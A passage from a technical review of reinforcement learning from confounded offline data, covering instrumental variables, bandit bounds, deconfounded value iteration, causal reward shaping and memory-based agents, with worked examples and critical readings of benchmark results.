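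This is a small gain, and the theory does not explain it. The proof requires an invertible matrix that links the full state to the previous visible state. In the test, the full state has eight values (four health states for each of two risk levels) and the visible state has four. The matrix is therefore eight by four, and only a square matrix can be invertible. The same mismatch occurs whenever the hidden variable has more than one value, so the condition as written excludes the cases the method is meant for.

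The correction also covers only the rewards. The model still uses the recorded next-state probabilities, which depend on how the doctor responded to risk.

### Instruments

An *instrument* is a recorded variable that changes the demonstrator's action, is independent of U, and affects the reward and next state only through that action.

Suppose a drug's availability varies from day to day for reasons unrelated to the patients. Doctors treat 80% of patients when it is plentiful and 30% when it is scarce, and the recovery rates are 56% and 46%. If h(1) and h(0) are the recovery rates with and without treatment, then

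0.8 × h(1) + 0.2 × h(0) = 0.56

0.3 × h(1) + 0.7 × h(0) = 0.46

so h(1) = 0.6 and h(0) = 0.4. Doctors may have chosen sicker patients for treatment on both kinds of day, but this doesn't bias the result, because the patients as a whole were equally ill on both.

The method fails if shortages harm patients in other ways. If a nursing shortage also lowered recovery by 5 points on scarce days, the estimated benefit would rise from 20 points to 30. A weak instrument makes such errors worse. If scarcity changed the share of treated patients by only 5 points, the same nursing shortage would add 100 points to the estimate.

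The two equations also assume that U changes the reward by the same amount whatever the action. The coin example violates this assumption. Suppose a sign reading "play 1" appears in a random half of the rounds, and the demonstrator always obeys it. The average reward in these rounds is 0.5, so h(1) = 0.5. In the other rounds, the demonstrator follows the coin as before, playing each action half the time, and the average reward is 0.9. The second equation is then 0.5 × h(1) + 0.5 × h(0) = 0.9, which gives h(0) = 1.3, an impossible value because no reward exceeds 1. The equations fail even though the sign is random and affects the reward only through the action, because the effect of the action depends entirely on the coin.

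Liao and colleagues' method uses instruments and also allows the datasets to come from environments that differ from the agent's own. They give the example of controlling an influenza strain in one region using data about the same strain elsewhere and about related strains in the same region. No single dataset has to match the agent's environment, but together the datasets must cover every part of it.

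In the basic version, one dataset has the same reward rule as the target, and another has the same distribution of a side variable W, which affects the reward but is not affected by the action. Instruments in the first dataset reveal h(w,x,s), the average reward for each combination of side variable, action and state. The method then averages h over the values of W in the second dataset:

E[Y|s,do(x)] = E₂[h(W,x,s)|s]

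E₂ denotes an average over the second dataset. In another version, W is a step between the action and the reward, as in the front-door example, but a hidden variable may influence both the action and W. That influence would make the front-door formula wrong, so Liao and colleagues add proxies to correct for it.

For tasks with many steps, the instruments identify only the average next state, but planning requires the full distribution of next states. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the next state follows a normal distribution with a known spread around that average. If all their conditions hold, the bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one shrinks roughly like 1/√N, where N is the size of the smaller dataset. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps and is larger when the instruments are weak.

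They tested the method on simulated problems small enough to calculate the best policy exactly, and they report that the results support it. In their one-step simulation, the hidden variable influences the action, the side variable and the reward, while the instruments are constructed to be independent of it. The hidden variable's direct contribution to the reward is the same for every action, so the simulation does not test cases like the coin example, where the hidden variable determines which action is right.

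## How can a confounded dataset still speed up online learning?

An online agent will eventually learn the effects of its actions from its own experience alone. A dataset is still useful if it reduces the number of trials needed, which matters when each trial involves a patient or a car on the road. But if the dataset is confounded, simply adding its recorded rounds to the agent's own experience can be worse than not using the dataset at all.

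### Why pooling fails

Bareinboim and colleagues test pooling in the hypothetical clinic from the first section, where treatment 0 would cure more patients (40% against 30%) but looks worse in the physicians' records (0% against 37.5%). The learner uses UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm. In round t, it calculates an index for each action and picks the action with the highest one:

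index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / N)

N is the number of times the learner has tried the action. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, so the learner will retry an action that did badly in a few trials, but not one that did badly in many.

One version of the learner counts 5,000 recorded patients as its own trials. About 1,000 of them had treatment 0, and none recovered. The learner would need to give treatment 0 to another 3,000 patients before its pooled average reached 30%. But if it had not yet tried treatment 0 itself, that treatment's index would still be only about 0.14 after 10,000 new patients, compared with 0.36 for treatment 1. By the index formula, the learner would not try treatment 0 until after round 10¹⁹. In the simulation, the bias lasted all 10,000 rounds, while a learner that started with no data found the better treatment.

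Online data alone are enough because the agent's own choices are unconfounded, but they have a cost. Regret here is the reward lost relative to the best policy that the agent can execute, not relative to one that sees the hidden variable. For two actions whose true values differ by Δ, the regret of ordinary UCB after T rounds is at most

8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3) × Δ

With Δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 737 lost recoveries, compared with 1,000 for a learner that always chose the worse treatment. The bound grows only with the logarithm of T, so the average loss per round goes to zero as T grows.

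Several methods use the dataset to reduce this cost without pooling. Which ones apply depends mainly on who can see the hidden variable.

| Method | Hidden variable recorded? | Visible to the online agent? | Other main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on optimism | No | No | Rewards have known limits |
| Linear constraints | No | Yes | Rewards are linear in the features |
| Deconfounded value iteration | Yes, or a front-door variable is | No | Rewards and transitions are linear in known features |
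| Joint latent-variable model | No | No | The model is flexible enough |
| Reward shaping | No | No | Fresh confounders and a known maximum reward |

### Capping a bandit's optimism

Zhang and Bareinboim developed the first method in 2017 and extended it to sequential decisions in 2019. The learner calculates Manski's bounds, l and r, for each action from the dataset. It then runs UCB on its own experience only, but keeps each index within the bounds:

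capped index = min{max{index, l}, r}

Suppose treatment 1 is worse than before and would cure only 10% of patients. The recorded recovery rate is then 12.5% for treatment 1 and still 0% for treatment 0, so the worse treatment still looks better. Manski's bounds put the cure rate between 10% and 30% for treatment 1 and between 0% and 80% for treatment 0. These ranges overlap, so the dataset alone is not enough to rank the treatments.

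A few online trials can show which treatment is better. The capped index starts at 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.3 for treatment 1, so the learner gives treatment 0. As results come in, treatment 0's index falls towards 0.4 but stays above 0.3, so the learner almost never tries treatment 1. In Bareinboim and colleagues' simulation, it settled on the better treatment almost immediately. When treatment 1 instead cured 30% of patients, its cap was 0.5, above treatment 0's cure rate of 0.4, and the capped learner did about as well as ordinary UCB.

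In their theorem, the ln T term likewise disappears for every action whose cap is below the best action's value. For the 10% treatment, this reduces the regret bound over 10,000 rounds from about 247 to 1.3. The terms for the other actions stay the same, so the guarantee is never worse than that of ordinary UCB. However, the theorem takes the caps as given. In a small dataset, sampling error could push the best action's cap below that action's true value, so it would be safer to raise the caps.

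For rewards of 0 or 1, the cap can also be written as

r = 1 − P(x) × (1 − E[Y|x])

The cap for action x is 1 minus the share of all recorded rounds in which the demonstrator took x and failed. It is low only if the demonstrator often took the action and often failed with it. If the demonstrator always succeeded, every cap is 1 and has no effect. The lower bounds in the previous section, by contrast, are most useful when the demonstrator is good.

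For sequences of decisions, the learner keeps a set of models that fit its online experience and removes those that violate the bounds derived from the dataset. It follows the policy with the highest value under any remaining model, then updates the set. In a two-stage treatment example, the dataset places one transition probability between 0.419 and 0.434, a narrow range because the demonstrator nearly always chose that action. The range for the alternative action, which the demonstrator rarely chose, is 0.007 to 0.992.

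These bounds depend on the whole history, so they allow for a single hidden variable that affects every stage. But the regret bound of the underlying online algorithm grows with the number of possible histories. With two states and two actions at each of ten stages, there are about a million possible histories.

### Linear constraints

The second method is for an online agent that sees more than the dataset recorded, like the car in an earlier section that sees tail lights missing from the drone footage. *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data* (Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of chemotherapy records that omit patients' socioeconomic characteristics because of privacy rules. Doctors may have taken these characteristics into account, and a new system may be allowed to see them.

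They assume that the expected reward of each action is a weighted sum of d features, and that the dataset contains only L of them. In the coin example, the expected reward of action 1 is w₁ + w₂U, with true weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The learner has a dataset without the coin, but can see the coin when it plays.

In the dataset, action 1 has an average reward of 0.9. The coin showed 1 in 90% of those rounds, so

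w₁ + 0.9 × w₂ = 0.9

This equation is correct, even though 0.9 was a misleading estimate of what action 1 earns. The learner now needs only one more fact. If it plays action 1 when the coin shows 0 and earns nothing, then w₁ = 0, so w₂ = 1.

When the dataset records L of the d features, it provides L equations for each action, which leaves d − L unknowns to learn online. With 20 features, 15 of them recorded, the agent has to learn 5 unknowns per action instead of 20. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this reduces the regret bound by a factor related to the number of recorded features.

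The coefficient in front of w₂ can't be calculated from a dataset that omits the hidden features, because it describes how those features relate to the visible ones when the demonstrator takes a particular action. An agent that sees all the features could estimate it by asking the demonstrator what they would do in new situations. If the demonstrator is no longer available, the learner needs another source for this information.

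### Deconfounded value iteration

The third method applies in the reverse case, where the dataset contains the confounder but the online agent cannot see it. Wang and colleagues adjust the Bellman equation for this case, as an earlier section described. Their algorithm, DOVI (deconfounded optimistic value iteration), combines the adjustment with online exploration.

It describes each combination of state, action and confounder by d features, f(s,x,u). The online agent doesn't see u, so for its own experience it uses the average

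f̄(s,x) = Σᵤ P(u|s) × f(s,x,u)

Before each online run, the algorithm works backwards from the last step:

1. It fits one set of weights to both kinds of data by least squares, using f for the recorded steps and f̄ for the online steps. The quantity it predicts is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
2. It adds a bonus to each action's estimated value. The bonus is larger if trying the action would provide more information about the weights.
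3. It sets the policy to choose the action with the highest total in each state.

The coin example has one weight for each combination of action and coin side. A recorded round with action 1 gives information about one of these weights, while an online round with action 1 gives information about the average of the action's two weights. A large dataset gives estimates of 0 and 1 for these two weights, so the agent knows before it plays that action 1 earns 0.5 on average.

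The bonus also deals with missing overlap. If the demonstrator always matched the coin, one of action 1's weights would be unknown, so DOVI would give that action a large bonus. The agent would then try it and learn the average directly.

Wang and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most proportional to

Δ_H × √(d³H³T)

where H is the number of steps in a run and T is the total number of online steps. Without the factor Δ_H, this is the bound for learning online from nothing. If both kinds of data are spread evenly over the features, Δ_H is about √ln(1 + K/(n + d)), where K is the number of online runs and n the number of recorded ones. For 1,000 online runs and 10 features, 100,000 recorded runs reduce it from 2.1 to 0.1.

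This guarantee is stronger than the caps', because the regret bound can become arbitrarily small with enough records, but it also requires stronger assumptions. The recorded variables must close every back-door path, rewards and transitions must be linear in the features, and the algorithm must be given either P(u|s) or the averaged features in advance. When the dataset omits the confounder, a variant called DOVI⁺ uses a recorded front-door variable. It treats this variable as an extra state between the action and its result, which doubles the number of steps.

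### One model for both kinds of data

Gasse and colleagues instead train a single model on both kinds of data. The model includes a hidden variable, how the environment responds to it, and the demonstrator's rule for choosing actions based on it. Training uses the demonstrator's rule to fit the recorded runs and the agent's own policy to fit the online runs. Afterward, the agent discards the demonstrator's rule, averages over the hidden variable, and plans with the resulting predictions.

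The recorded runs help because they rule out many models. The demonstrator pressed button A in 60% of the recorded rounds, and the door always opened. In any model that reproduces this, button A must open the door at least 60% of the time for an agent that can't see the light. Suppose a colour-blind agent presses A ten times and the door opens four times. It would estimate a success rate of 40% from its own experience alone, but the joint model would estimate 60%, which is the true rate in this example.

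With unlimited recorded data, any model that fits must satisfy Manski's bounds, whatever the demonstrator did. This guarantee requires a hidden variable with enough possible values and a training procedure that finds a good fit, and neither is certain in a large problem. In the later journal version, Gasse and colleagues report that naive use of the confounded data slowed learning in experiments on small synthetic problems, while the joint model sped it up.

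### Potential-based reward shaping

A dataset can also influence the rewards that the agent learns from. Reward shaping adds rewards to guide the agent before the real ones arrive. But if an agent gets a bonus for every step towards the goal and no penalty for stepping away, it can collect more reward by walking back and forth than by reaching it.

Ng, Harada and Russell solved this problem in 1999 with potential-based reward shaping (PBRS). The designer gives each state a score φ, called its potential, and the agent learns from the reward plus the change in potential:

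y′ₕ = yₕ + φₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − φₕ(sₕ)

When these rewards are added up over a run, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential after the last step is zero, only the first one remains:

Σₕ y′ₕ = Σₕ yₕ − φ₁(s₁)

The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. A badly wrong potential can therefore make the best policies harder to find, but it can't change which policies are best.

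The ideal potential is V*(s), the average return of the best executable policy from state s. With this potential, the expected shaped reward for taking action x in state s is Q*(s,x) − V*(s), where Q*(s,x) is the average return if the agent takes x and then continues optimally. This difference is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one, so the agent sees a mistake immediately instead of many steps later.

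The robot in the hallway shows what happens if the potential comes from confounded data. When stable, it can take a small step, which moves it forward and gives a reward of 1, or a big step, which gives no reward and makes it unstable. An unstable robot that can't see the right step size fails once on average before it recovers, and each failure gives a reward of −1. If the goal is d steps away and there is plenty of time, V* is therefore d when the robot is stable and d − 1 when it is unstable.

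The competent demonstrator always recovers at once, so both states appear to be worth d in that dataset. The two potentials give the following shaped rewards.

| Action when stable | Using V* | Using the demonstrator's values |
|---|---|---|
| Small step | 1 + (d − 1) − d = 0 | 1 + (d − 1) − d = 0 |
| Big step | 0 + (d − 1) − d = −1 | 0 + d − d = 0 |

An agent given the correct potential can tell immediately that the big step is a mistake. If the potential comes from the demonstrator's values instead, both actions look equally good, and the agent has to learn by itself how bad it is to lose its balance.

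### An upper bound as the potential

The agent needs V*, but a confounded dataset doesn't determine it. In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, Li and colleagues use an upper bound instead. It is the optimistic version of the equation for L in the previous section:

V̄ₕ(s) = maxₓ [P(x|s) × {E[Y|s,x] + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,x) × V̄ₕ₊₁(s′)} + P(¬x|s) × {b + max_s′ V̄ₕ₊₁(s′)}]

Here the best case replaces the worst case, and b is the highest possible reward. If there are several datasets, the potential of a state is the lowest of its upper bounds.

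An upper bound makes a better potential than a lower one because overestimating a state's value leads the agent to visit it and correct the error, whereas underestimating a good state may keep the agent from ever visiting it. Potentials have this effect because, for a fixed sequence of experience, a Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same choices as one without shaping whose initial value estimates equal the potentials. The bound also has to be reasonably tight, since giving every state the highest conceivable value would provide no guidance.

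The program that computes the bound skips any action that the demonstrator never took in a state, whereas the equation would give such an action the most optimistic value. The computed bound can therefore be too low. For example, the competent demonstrator always takes a big step when stable, so with one step left and the goal out of reach, the program would give the stable state a value of 0, even though a small step would earn 1. This error cannot change which policy is best, but the regret guarantee below no longer applies.

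### Q-UCB with shaping

Li and colleagues add their potential to Q-UCB, a version of Q-learning that, like UCB, gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. All value estimates start at zero. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the action with the highest current estimate Q(s,x), then observes the reward y and the next state s′.
2. It calculates the shaped reward y′ and the bonus b_t = c√(Hφ_m²ι/t), where t is the number of times it has taken this action in this state, φ_m is the highest potential, c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic term.
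3. It moves Q(s,x) towards y′ + V(s′) + b_t, by a fraction (H + 1)/(H + t) of the difference.
4. It sets V(s) to the highest Q-value in the state, but no higher than φ(s).

The original Q-UCB starts every estimate at H, the highest possible return if each reward is at most 1. Its bonus is c√(H³ι/t), which the new formula also gives when φ_m = H. If the dataset shows that no state can be worth more than H/4, the new bonus is a quarter as large. The original algorithm would need 16 times as many visits to reduce its bonus to the same size.

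The regret bound has two parts. Let Δ(s,x) be the smallest amount, over all steps, by which action x falls short of the best action in state s. Apart from logarithmic factors, each pair of a state and a suboptimal action contributes at most

H³φ_m² / Δ(s,x) or H⁴φ_m² / Δ(s,x)

The smaller term applies when the potential already shows that the action is bad enough. Since φ_m is at most H, Li and colleagues simplify the terms to H⁵/Δ(s,x) and H⁶/Δ(s,x). The H⁶/Δ(s,x) term matches the known bound for Q-UCB without shaping. For a task with 20 steps, the smaller term is a twentieth of the larger one.

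How often the smaller term applies is less clear. In terms of the original rewards, the proof requires that at some step

y + 2 × E[φₕ₊₁(s′)] + Δ(s,x) < V*ₕ(s)

This condition is demanding because the next state's potential counts twice. An action that leads to a dead end can satisfy it, but one that leads to a slightly worse but still valuable state usually cannot. The dead end qualifies because its potential is zero and a mistake early in the run loses more reward than the same mistake near the end. In many tasks, the factor φ_m² may therefore be the more important improvement, since it benefits every pair if the potentials are well below H.

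The guarantee assumes that every potential is at least V* and at most H and, as in the CMDP, that the environment draws a new confounder at each step. The algorithm stores a separate estimate for each state and action, so it suits only small problems. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* extends the idea to simulated robots.

### The windy grids

Li and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with wind. When the agent moves, the wind pushes it one extra cell, so an agent that moves right in a north wind lands one cell to the right and one cell down. The demonstrators can sense the wind, but the learner can't, and the datasets don't record it. The reward is -0.1 for each step, 0.2 for a coin, and -1 for touching lava, which also ends the run.

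In two of the worlds, a north wind usually blows, and the air is still only 20% of the time in the easy version and 30% in the hard one. An L-shaped route along the left and lower walls is safe in any wind. One demonstrator takes this route, while a bolder one goes north of the lava but moves only when the air is still. The northern route therefore looks safe in the bolder demonstrator's data, but an agent that can't sense the wind would often be blown into the lava there.

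A third lava world, the maze, has three coins. An agent without wind information has a good chance of getting the middle one, but the other two are traps for it. Another world is empty, with no lava. The air there is still 60% of the time, and otherwise the wind is equally likely to come from each direction.

The baselines included Q-UCB without shaping and Q-UCB with potentials taken directly from the recorded values. These potentials used the minimum, maximum or average over three datasets. Li and colleagues also tested BCQ, a deep-learning method for offline data. The table gives the share of states in which each learned policy chose an optimal action.

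| Method | Empty | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Lava maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping with the causal upper bound | 76% | 70% | 81% | 90% |
| Shaping with average recorded values | 74% | 50% | 49% | 24% |
| Shaping with maximum recorded values | 73% | 52% | 59% | 33% |
| Shaping with minimum recorded values | 72% | 49% | 30% | 24% |
| Q-UCB without shaping | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| BCQ | 79% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
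| Shaping combined with BCQ | 88% | 31% | 22% | 3% |

In the empty world, the Q-UCB learners with shaping had similar regret, because the causal bound could add little. BCQ did slightly better than the causal bound there, and shaping combined with BCQ did best. In the lava worlds, only the causal bound led the agent efficiently to the right route. Potentials from the recorded values drew the agent towards the northern route, where the wind kept blowing it into the lava.

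The low-scoring baselines had not found the best policy within the 20,000 training steps allowed in the lava worlds. They were still learning the same task, since shaping preserves the optimal policies. With the causal bound, the agent also ended up with a suboptimal action in 10% to 30% of the states in those worlds.

The comparison with unshaped Q-UCB exaggerates the benefit. Q-UCB is designed for rewards between 0 and 1 and starts every estimate at H, which was 20 in the lava worlds, although most rewards there were negative. It would need many visits to correct these starting values, so Li and colleagues expected it to do badly. The other shaping methods are a fairer comparison because they also start from zero.

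The datasets were also unusually helpful. In the empty world and the two simpler lava worlds, one of the three demonstrators acted completely at random. That demonstrator's data were unconfounded, so a learner given this information could have estimated the effects of actions directly from them. The regret results are averages over only three runs. However, the wind fits the assumption of fresh confounders much better than the hidden opponents in the Atari tests did.

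## Can memory replace a missing sensor?

Memory can replace a missing sensor only if what the agent remembers contains evidence about the hidden variable's current value. In the coin example, whether it does depends on how often the environment tosses the coin. Suppose an agent that cannot see the coin plays ten rounds and sees its reward after each one.

If the environment tosses the coin before every round, earlier rewards contain no information about the next toss. The agent averages 0.5 per round, so its expected total over ten rounds is 5, however good its memory is. If a single toss settles all ten rounds, the first reward reveals the result of the toss. The agent then repeats its first action if it won and switches if it lost. It averages 0.5 in the first round and earns 1 in each of the other nine, so its expected total is 9.5, compared with 5 for an agent without memory.

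Many real confounders fall between fresh and persistent. If the coin turns over between rounds with probability 10%, the last reward reveals which side was up, and that side is still up 90% of the time. The agent then expects 0.5 in the first round and 0.9 in each of the next nine, for a total of 8.6. Persistence helps only if the agent sees something that depends on the coin. If it received all its rewards as a lump sum at the end, it would expect 5 even if the coin never turned over.

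### The belief state

When each clue is unreliable, the agent has to combine several of them. The standard tool for this is the *belief state* b(z), which gives the probability of each value z of the hidden part of the state, given everything the agent has observed and done. After action x and a new observation o′, Schulte and Poupart update it as follows:

b′(z′) = α × P(o′|z′,o,x) × Σ_z P(z′|z,o,x) × b(z)

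The sum updates the old belief to account for changes in the hidden state. The factor before it gives more weight to values of z′ that make the new observation likely, and α scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose the coin stays fixed, but matching it wins only 80% of the time and missing it wins 20% of the time. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the coin shows 1, plays 1 and wins. Because the agent observes the reward, its belief rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. A second win with action 1 would raise it to 0.94, while a loss would bring it back to 0.5. If the environment tossed the coin again before every round, the belief would return to 0.5 each time.

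The best action depends only on the current observation and the current belief, so the agent can treat the two together as the state of an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent can execute any such policy because it computes its belief from its own observations and actions. Updating the belief exactly requires a model of the environment, so in practice many agents instead use a *recurrent neural network*, which carries a set of numbers from step to step and learns which parts of the past to keep in them.

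The update formula assumes that the recorded actions came from an executable policy. In Schulte and Poupart's proof, Bayes' theorem gives a sum that contains P(z|history, x), the probability of the hidden state given the history and the latest action. The formula replaces this with b(z), which leaves out the latest action. The two are equal only if the action gives no further information about z, which is the definition of an executable policy.

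A demonstrator who sees the coin violates this condition. The correct probability is then proportional to b(z) × π_b(x|z), where π_b is the behaviour policy. When the demonstrator in the original coin example plays 1, the belief that the coin shows 1 should rise from 0.5 to 0.9 before any reward arrives. This inference about the demonstrator's coin is sound, but a blind agent would be wrong to draw it from its own decision to play 1. The next section describes what happens when a trained network does so.

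Long records can also reveal a persistent trait of the people in them. Kausik and colleagues used a sepsis simulator to test their method of grouping runs. They hid the patients' diabetes status and used 60 steps per run. They also withheld glucose levels during the grouping, because these depend on diabetes and would have made the task too easy. Their estimates were still clearly better than those of a method that ignored the hidden trait. But a newly admitted patient has no long record yet, so the agent has to make the first few treatment decisions without one.

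### Velocity from positions, and positions from velocity

Velocity is the simplest example of a missing measurement that memory can recover. If a ball is 2.00 metres away in one camera frame and 2.10 metres away in the next, 0.05 seconds later, it is moving away at 2 metres per second. An agent that remembers one earlier frame therefore does not need a speed sensor. A single frame of an Atari game is not the full state for the same reason, so researchers usually treat four consecutive frames as the full state.

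Recovering position from velocities is harder, because the agent has to know where it started and add up every movement since. A constant velocity error of 0.01 metres per second becomes a position error of 0.6 metres after a minute. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction for simulated robots in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. A robot that observes only positions needs a few past steps, but one that observes only velocities has to integrate over its history.

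Even a perfect memory may not fully replace a missing sensor. In the game Battleship, a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. Tao and colleagues compare a player who sees only whether the last shot hit, a player with a chart of all previous hits and misses, and a player who also sees the ships. With good memory, the first player can do as well as the second, but neither can match the third, because no past shot reveals what lies under an untouched square.

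They also found that a recurrent agent's better scores do not always come from recovering missing information. Recurrent agents that saw only the positions of the Ant and Walker robots beat agents without memory that saw the full state, so a recurrent network can evidently change learning in other ways. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend testing memory on tasks where, with the same learning method, extra state information improves the score. On the tasks they selected this way, with 30 runs each, three kinds of memory agent all scored higher than the agent without memory and lower than the agent given the extra state information.

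### Hiding a robot's sensors

The Hopper without a thigh angle, mentioned in earlier sections, is one of 18 environments in which *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* compares memory with reward shaping. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim made these environments from six simulated tasks by removing between one and four numbers from the agent's observations. A robot hops, runs or walks in four of the tasks, and a robotic hand opens a door or moves a ball in the other two.

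Each task came with a dataset of two to four million steps, recorded by demonstrators of varying skill. Juliani and colleagues removed the same numbers from these datasets and used them to estimate an upper bound on the value of each visible state. They used the bound as the potential in PBRS while soft actor-critic (SAC) learned online. They compared this agent with four others:

- Plain SAC had no memory and no dataset.
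- A second agent used potentials from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that guards against poor coverage but assumes no hidden confounders.
- A third used potentials from T-REX, which infers a reward function from demonstrations.
- Recurrent SAC had a memory but no dataset.

The agents trained for one million steps on the walking robots and three million on the hand. Each score below is an agent's best average return during training, averaged over five runs (three for recurrent SAC), with one standard deviation. With the full state, SAC scores about 3,500 on Hopper, 12,400 on HalfCheetah, 4,050 on Walker2D and 4,000 on Ant.

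| Robot | Missing numbers | Plain SAC | Causal shaping | Recurrent SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Thigh angle | 1,450 ± 1,123 | 2,762 ± 836 | 2,432 ± 1,067 |
| Hopper | Torso angle | 2,073 ± 1,424 | 2,252 ± 1,081 | 562 ± 72 |
| Hopper | Forward and vertical speed | 655 ± 155 | 1,037 ± 210 | 1,978 ± 1,347 |
| Hopper | All four turning speeds (7 to 10) | 372 ± 19 | 1,442 ± 1,449 | 3,468 ± 124 |
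| Hopper | All four angles (1 to 4) | 304 ± 30 | 305 ± 15 | 460 ± 95 |
| HalfCheetah | Body angle | 2,013 ± 32 | 2,055 ± 24 | 7,957 ± 645 |
| HalfCheetah | Forward speed (8) | 896 ± 494 | 1,103 ± 216 | 7,939 ± 851 |
| Walker2D | Forward speed | 3,640 ± 208 | 4,295 ± 373 | 1,105 ± 51 |
| Ant | Forward speed | 3,084 ± 607 | 3,389 ± 1,137 | 994 ± 4 |
| Ant | One turning speed (16) | 3,750 ± 896 | 2,963 ± 1,369 | 1,225 ± 448 |

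When Hopper's turning speeds are hidden, an agent with memory can estimate them from how much each angle changes between steps. Such an agent scored almost as well as one with the full state. (Juliani and colleagues call the missing numbers accelerations, but the Farama Foundation, which publishes the simulator, lists them as angular velocities.) When the angles were hidden instead, no agent learned to hop well, and the best score was 557, for shaping with CQL. In HalfCheetah, though, a recurrent agent recovered much of the loss from a missing body angle, so working out angles from speeds is harder but not hopeless.

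On Walker2D and Ant, recurrent SAC did much worse than plain SAC. The recurrent network must have been harder to train. Missing information cannot explain the gap, because an agent with memory can always ignore its memory and act as the plain agent does. Juliani and colleagues also attribute the gap to training, citing the larger number of inputs and tasks that end when the robot falls.

With shaping, by contrast, the agent still chooses its actions from the visible state alone, and the potential only helps it find a good policy sooner. The shaped agent scored about 2,762 without the thigh angle, so a policy with no memory can earn that much without the sensor. The plain agent's 1,450 was therefore far from the best it could have done. Of the 2,050 points it lost compared with the full state, at least 1,312 were due to slow or unsuccessful learning rather than to the missing sensor itself.

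Causal shaping also sped up learning. When Hopper's forward speed was hidden, the agent with causal shaping reached a return of 3,000 after about 400,000 steps, while the agent without shaping took almost 900,000. Their final scores were similar.

### How consistent is the advantage?

Juliani and colleagues write that their method "consistently outperforms" unshaped agents and shaping methods that ignore confounding. The averages mostly support this. Causal shaping scored higher than plain SAC in 15 of the 18 environments, than shaping with CQL in 14, and than shaping with T-REX in 12. Five of the 15 wins over plain SAC were by less than 3%.

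Whether memory or causal shaping does better depends on whether one compares means or medians. Juliani and colleagues divide each score by plain SAC's score in the same environment. Recurrent SAC then has a higher mean than causal shaping (1.93 against 1.29) but a lower median (0.89 against 1.09). It made very large gains in a few environments, and two of them account for more than half of its total: Hopper without turning speeds (9.3 times plain SAC's score) and HalfCheetah without forward speed (8.9 times). It did worse than plain SAC in most of the others. Causal shaping usually brought small gains, and it beat recurrent SAC in 12 of the 18 environments.

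Causal shaping's mean also depends on one environment, and it would fall from 1.29 to 1.14 without the result for Hopper's turning speeds. The standard deviation there is larger than the average score, so the five runs must have differed greatly.

Many other spreads overlap. For the missing thigh angle, the gain of 1,312 is about 2.1 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with five runs per agent. The evidence is stronger for Hopper without its leg angle (3,283 ± 127 against 3,582 ± 37) and for Walker2D without forward speed. But causal shaping's advantage on Walker2D had almost vanished by the last step of training, when it averaged 3,632 and plain SAC averaged 3,580. Taking each agent's best score favours methods whose performance fluctuates. At the last step, causal shaping scored higher than plain SAC in 13 environments. Its largest relative gain was on the door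 task, where plain SAC had lost most of its earlier improvement.

Tuning may also have helped. Juliani and colleagues multiplied the shaping rewards by a factor β and chose the best of four values for each task. Plain SAC had no corresponding setting.

Shaping did not help at either end of the difficulty scale. Ant without one turning speed had little to gain, because plain SAC already earned 94% of the full-state return, and the shaped agent did worse. Hopper without any angles had much to gain, but the shaping potential did not help. In Hopper, Juliani and colleagues measured how strongly each hidden number was related to future rewards, given everything the agent could see. The benefit of shaping rose with this measure, then fell for the numbers that scored highest.

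None of the five agents combined memory with causal shaping. Memory supplies information that the visible state lacks, but the recurrent agents' main weakness was slow learning. A shaping potential makes learning faster, so the combination would be worth testing.

### The theory and the test

The upper bound comes from the optimistic form of the Causal Bellman Optimality Equation, and the theorem behind it assumes that confounders are drawn afresh at each step. A robot's joint angle instead persists from one step to the next, and the recurrent agents' best results depend on that persistence. Memory could not have recovered HalfCheetah's forward speed if the environment had drawn it afresh at each step.

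With persistent confounders, the upper bound can fall below the true value. In the earlier example of a prize hidden in one of two rooms, suppose the demonstrator always goes to the wrong room. In the data, the demonstrator always finds an empty box, so the equation gives both rooms a value of 0. A blind agent that picks a room at random would find the prize half the time, so the true value is 0.5.

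Juliani and colleagues also had to change the equation, because it requires summing over discrete actions and searching through all states, and their robots' states and actions are continuous.

| In the equation | In the program | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the recorded action | Density of a fitted normal distribution | Either direction |
| Probability of all other actions | Density of one alternative action | Either direction |
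| Best action | Average over the demonstrator's actions | Lower |
| Best next state of all | Next state after the best sampled alternative | Lower |
| Highest possible reward | Highest recorded reward | Lower |

The program departs most from the equation by using densities instead of probabilities. A single exact force has probability zero under a continuous policy, so the program uses the height of the distribution's curve at that point. The two probabilities in the equation add up to 1, but densities need not. For a robot with three motors and a standard deviation of 0.1 on each, the density at the centre is about 64. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 0.06. As written, the formula could multiply a state's value many times over or shrink it to almost nothing. The program caps the result at the highest recorded reward divided by 1 − γ, which stops the value from growing without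 limit but does not stop it from shrinking.

The learned potential is therefore not a proven upper bound. PBRS still leaves the best policies unchanged, even with persistent confounders, if the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the return. The paper's formula uses the same factor for both, but its list of settings gives 0.99 for the return and 1 for the shaping. If the experiments used those settings, the potentials did not cancel completely, and at every step the agent received an extra reward of β × 0.01 times the potential of the state it reached. With the β of 0.1 used for Hopper, this extra reward is a tenth of the highest reward per step when the potential is at its cap, which could be enough to change which policy is best.

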